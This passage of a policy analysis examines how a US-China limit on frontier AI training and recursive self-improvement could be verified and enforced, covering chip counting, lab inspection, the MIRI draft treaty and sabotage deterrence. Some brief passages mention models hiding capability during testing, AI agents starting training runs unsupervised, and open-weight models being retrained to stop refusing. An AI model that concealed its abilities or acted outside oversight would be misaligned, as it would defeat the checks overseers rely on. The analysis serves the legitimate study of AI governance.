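In a repeated game, retaliation supports cooperation only if it stops when the other side cooperates. A penalty that stays in place whatever China does gives it no reason to limit training. Washington could give China a reason by stating what limits it would have to accept, and what proof it would have to provide, to get particular chips. There is little public sign that Washington has done so. The same negotiators handle AI, tariffs and farm purchases, so any offer of chips would have to compete with the rest of their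 agenda.

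## Could a limit agreed by the United States and China be checked and enforced?

The United States and China could probably check a limit on the largest training runs with methods that already exist, because such runs need tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be much harder to check, because the evidence is inside laboratories that both countries want to keep secret. Enforcement is weaker still, because no court can fine either country, and the penalties they could impose on each other are mostly slow, out of proportion to a small breach, or hard to threaten credibly.

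### What an inspector would have to see

Each of Amodei's three levels of agreement calls for different evidence.

| Level | What an inspector would have to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Whether public models refuse to help, and what governments do with their own models | Government weapons work is secret |
| Testing before release | Test results, and proof that the released model is the one that passed | A model may be capable of more than it shows in a test |
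| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Which models do research inside each company, from what date, and with how much computing power | All of it happens out of public view |

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest limit to negotiate, but not the easiest to check. As ABC News describes it, the ban would cover both producing biological weapons with AI and allowing users to do so. Each government could check the second part from home by sending forbidden requests to the other's public models. Checking the first would require inspecting military laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention has operated for half a century without inspectors. Open-weight models are another problem, because people who download one can retrain it until it stops refusing.

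A testing rule is easier to police. Releases are public, so a missing test would be obvious. Amodei suggests that a global standards body might set the tests. That body could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and check that it matches the model the company sells. But the rule would not stop a company from using an untested model internally for months, and recursive self-improvement happens during internal use.

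Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a full form of recursive self-improvement that would need no people. A speed limit would have to apply earlier, while people still take part, so it would need a measure of progress. Obvious indicators, such as the amount of code written, are misleading. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, and that the company's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. METR later estimated the gain in actual progress at about twofold. The periods differ, but an inspector who watched only code would have badly overestimated the pace.

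AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by the date at which AI above a given level of capability appears. A limit defined this way is closer to what people worry about, but an inspector can check it only by testing a finished model, by which time a company may already have broken the limit. A waiting period is much easier to check, because the inspector needs only dates and usage records.

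### Counting and locating chips

The main verification proposals would count chips, monitor training runs or put inspectors inside laboratories.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How much computing power a country has, and where | What the chips are doing | Usable now for large sites, unproven for small ones |
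| Monitoring training runs | Whether a declared data center is training a large model | Activity at undeclared sites, and most research by existing models | Possible with inspectors on site; reliable remote checks are probably years away |
| Whole-lab inspection | What researchers and their AI agents are working on | Projects at laboratories nobody has declared | Needs no new technology, but rival states have never tried it on AI |

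AI chips are well suited to counting because they are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. Scher notes that one H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power, uses about as much electricity as an average home. He guesses that about three factories make nearly all the processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines those factories need, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips use. These details date from 2025. They fit Nvidia better than Huawei, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

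Chips already in use are harder to track. Scher helped write *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. According to the draft's commentary, a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

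How much this matters depends on the limit. The draft's authors calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At the same rate, larger hidden clusters would need these times:

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 2 years | 200 years |
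| 1,000 chips | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 chips | 28 hours | 4 months |

A ban at 10^24 could therefore fail if inspectors missed a single cluster of 1,000 chips. A limit of 10^27, ten times the threshold in the American state laws, would be far easier to police. Even a cheat willing to train for two years would need about 16,000 chips, which intelligence services could probably find. However, the Chinese government's own records may omit smuggled chips, so even an honest declaration could be wrong.

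### Better methods wear down the limit

Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. The MIRI team would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Researchers also keep finding more efficient methods. By the estimate the team uses, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

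At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 after a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. If AI systems doubled the rate of improvement, the same reduction would take about two years. The rate is also an average that includes sudden jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold on its own.

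Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. A cap on computing power is therefore best understood as a temporary measure. It lasts longest if governments adopt it while dangerous models still need a very large number of chips.

### Watching what the chips do

When a company trains a large model, groups of chips typically each process part of the data and then exchange corrections to the model after every step. Answering users' questions requires far less traffic between groups. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups so that the chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at training. Scher warns that the restriction might stop working if developers get better at training across separate sites. Newer training methods also use much of their computation to generate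 practice answers, which looks more like ordinary use.

Another method is for operators to declare what their chips did and for inspectors to rerun a small part of the work elsewhere. If the results match, the declaration is probably true. But inspectors would need the code and data, which companies are anxious to protect.

Ideally, the chips would report on or limit their own use, but the mechanisms for this would have to work even if the state that owns the chips tried to defeat them. The MIRI draft relies on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure against a capable government, provided that government feared being caught. Weaker versions might take months. Until secure mechanisms exist, the draft would require inspectors to stay on site and operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

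These methods were designed mainly to detect training, and one of their assumptions now seems out of date. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI development much just by running. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that current models are. The team had already argued that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to use more invasive means to control how people run models as well as how they train them. An inspector would need to distinguish a model fixing a customer's software from one improving its successor, and measurements of power and network traffic are unlikely to reveal the difference.

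### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose a low-tech answer called whole-lab inspection. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI laboratories. The inspectors could walk around, question staff, and read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja think this would be simple to set up because AI companies already keep most of these records.

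To check a speed limit, inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most computing power and ask whether each was research into stronger models. They could also check how long AI agents worked unsupervised and whether an AI system had started a training run by itself. AI tools would help them search the logs. Of the three methods, only this kind of inspection could distinguish permitted research from forbidden research with much confidence.

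Inspectors who answered to a rival government would be far more intrusive than the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, who work under agreements with the companies. They could probably catch a company that skipped a 60-day wait, but METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic suggests that they could not enforce a precise cap on the rate of progress.

Whole-lab inspection also depends on counting chips, because a government could open its famous laboratories to inspectors and run a secret one elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, then checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks should reveal a secret laboratory big enough to rival the largest ones, but they might miss a small team with a few hundred chips.

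### Inspection that reveals too much

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from technical experts. Governments had to make that judgment because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and every visit was also a chance to spy.

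The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed a general theory of this difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A government will limit its weapons only if it can verify that its rival is doing the same. But what it learns may also help it defeat that rival in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to catch cheating without making the inspected country unsafe, and often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the Cold War, in the arms competition between the world wars, and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991.

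The payoffs in Gan's model of a pause show how this can happen. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so a country will refuse to sign if inspection would expose secrets worth more than 1.5 to it. Deterring cheating takes about a 32 percent chance of detection. If the least intrusive inspection that provides that chance exposes secrets worth 1.6 to each country, the two will race, even though both would have preferred a pause without that exposure.

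Inspections can reveal secrets, and this problem is severe for AI laboratories. Inspectors who read a company's logs to confirm that it is not doing forbidden research would also learn how it does its permitted research. They can count a rival's missiles without learning how to build them, but they may be able to use a rival's code the same week they read it. Even if both sides had equal access, the side that is ahead would have more to lose.

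Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak. Employees change companies, researchers publish, and intelligence services can bribe insiders or break into networks. They are right that inspection would reveal less to a rival than it seems to if the rival could steal the same information anyway. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that the company still has secrets worth keeping. A rival with permanent access to everything would also learn far more than it could from spies who get only part of it.

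Negotiators can reduce the problem by choosing evidence that reveals little else. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors posted outside a missile factory could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but did not enter the factory. Inspectors could similarly measure a data center's electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside, though this would give them only clues. A waiting period has an advantage here because inspectors would need only a narrow set of records. But Daley warns that AI will make inspectors better at inferring secrets from the same data, so a compromise that is safe today may expose too much later.

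He also considers a smaller bargain, in which each country declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to slow down. This would reduce the risk of an unwelcome surprise. But if the leading country expected a small advantage to become permanent, it would still refuse, because early warning mainly helps the country that is behind.

### What a full treaty would look like

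The MIRI draft is one of the most complete attempts to put such machinery into legal language. It goes well beyond Amodei's speed limit, since its aim is a halt that could last for decades, and he considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It would sort training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
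| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its 2024 model V3, so the ban would stop every new frontier model. Companies could still run their old ones. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

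The draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because such advances would otherwise make the limit less effective. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. The authors estimate that the top companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes this conceivable. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. It gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research, because watching a few thousand people would then reveal less of it.

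*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), separates two kinds of nuclear inspection that AI proposals often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting material from civilian nuclear programs to weapons. Under arms control treaties, rivals check each other. The MIRI draft deliberately uses both. An international technical body would register chips, approve training methods and coordinate inspections. It would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would also rely on their own intelligence services.

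A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which might extend to destroying chips.

However, the council can act only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own suspicious site or a finding that it had cheated. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a requested inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, though no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The two countries might refuse to sign without a veto, but a veto would leave enforcement against either country to the other.

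The procedure is also slow compared with how quickly a country could break the limit. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the council orders a visit. That is quick by diplomatic standards, but a country with 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the draft's limit in 28 hours. The delay would matter much less if the limit were high enough to take months to break.

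### Deciding when the limit should end

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it might end. Finke reviewed eight comparable arrangements, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole arrangement. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. He argues that a condition for loosening an AI limit should above all reflect the real danger and then, in order of importance, leave governments some freedom, be easy to verify and have worked before.

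The candidates he considers all have drawbacks:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the time preparing to race as soon as it passed.
- A period without AI accidents is fairly easy to measure. But someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident, and a quiet period under the limit would not prove that stronger models were safe.
- A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled.
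- A technical test can give false comfort. Finke cites a system that no tester fully defeated in 3,000 hours of trying. When its developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days.

This is why Finke would give a new organization five years to propose the conditions. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An impatient government could therefore reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. The limit would also weaken over time. With methods improving threefold a year, a run permitted at the end of five years could produce a model that would take 243 times as much computing power to train today.

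Finke assumes that great powers would obey mainly to protect their reputations, since no one could force them to. Reputation has not always been enough. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later tested nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, three years before the treaty expired.

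### Leaving the agreement or cutting off trade

The simplest penalty for a breach is for the other country to stop complying too. That country needs nobody's permission, and it can start quickly if it has idle chips. The threat is stronger coming from the United States than from China, because the United States has more hardware to race with. But the threat is hard to believe if the injured country thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe, as in Gan's most dangerous scenario.

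Withdrawal is too large a response to most violations. No government would abandon a treaty because its rival registered some chips a month late, so small breaches might go unpunished and grow. The threat of a more limited response would be more credible. If one country exceeded the limit on a training run, the other could carry out a single run of the same size. That would remove the violator's advantage without ending the agreement, but it would also double the danger the limit was supposed to prevent.

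Trade sanctions are easier to adjust, and Washington has shown it is willing to use them by restricting chip sales to China since 2022. But chips already in a data center keep working, so a ban on new ones might take a year or more to have much effect. Cutting off rented computing power would work within days, because the owner of a data center can lock a customer out. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the threat helped bring Washington to a truce.

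Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to obtain a mutual deal. If they are right about China's motives, a threat alone is unlikely to be enough, and China would also need something in return. The most obvious reward is access to AI chips, which members could normally buy from one another under the MIRI draft. Amodei rules this out because he wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

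In theory, engineers could build a much faster penalty into the chips themselves. Finke describes proposals in which each country would hold keys to the other's AI hardware and could stop it by withholding them. Governments could limit the shutdown to one data center. But this requires secure chips that do not yet exist, and each country would have to give its main rival the power to shut down part of its economy.

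### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the harshest penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable its projects, covertly at first and, if that fails, by attacking its data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it already describes the situation between the great powers. It doesn't require a treaty. Choussat and Khoja treat sabotage as a fallback if either country refuses inspection.

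The threat of covert sabotage is credible because governments already do it. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. A nuclear-armed country might reasonably doubt a rival's threat to bomb its data centers, because the attacker would be risking a nuclear war to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

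Even successful sabotage may not have lasting effects. Iran replaced the centrifuges and later installed thousands more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began a larger nuclear weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. An AI developer could similarly restore its work from copies and move it somewhere harder to find.

Timing is the other difficulty. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this kind of deterrence depends on seeing a rival's progress, which is harder than its supporters admit. A government could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project. David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, has argued that rivals would have to draw the line well before full recursive self-improvement to leave time to respond. Drawing it earlier would be safer, but it would also mean threatening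 an attack over more ordinary research.

Inspection could supply the missing information, but a register of every large chip cluster would also be a list of targets. The MIRI draft treats this as an advantage, since a country whose chips are easy to strike has less hope of racing ahead. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, it also gives a government that fears sabotage a reason to hide its chips or refuse to sign.
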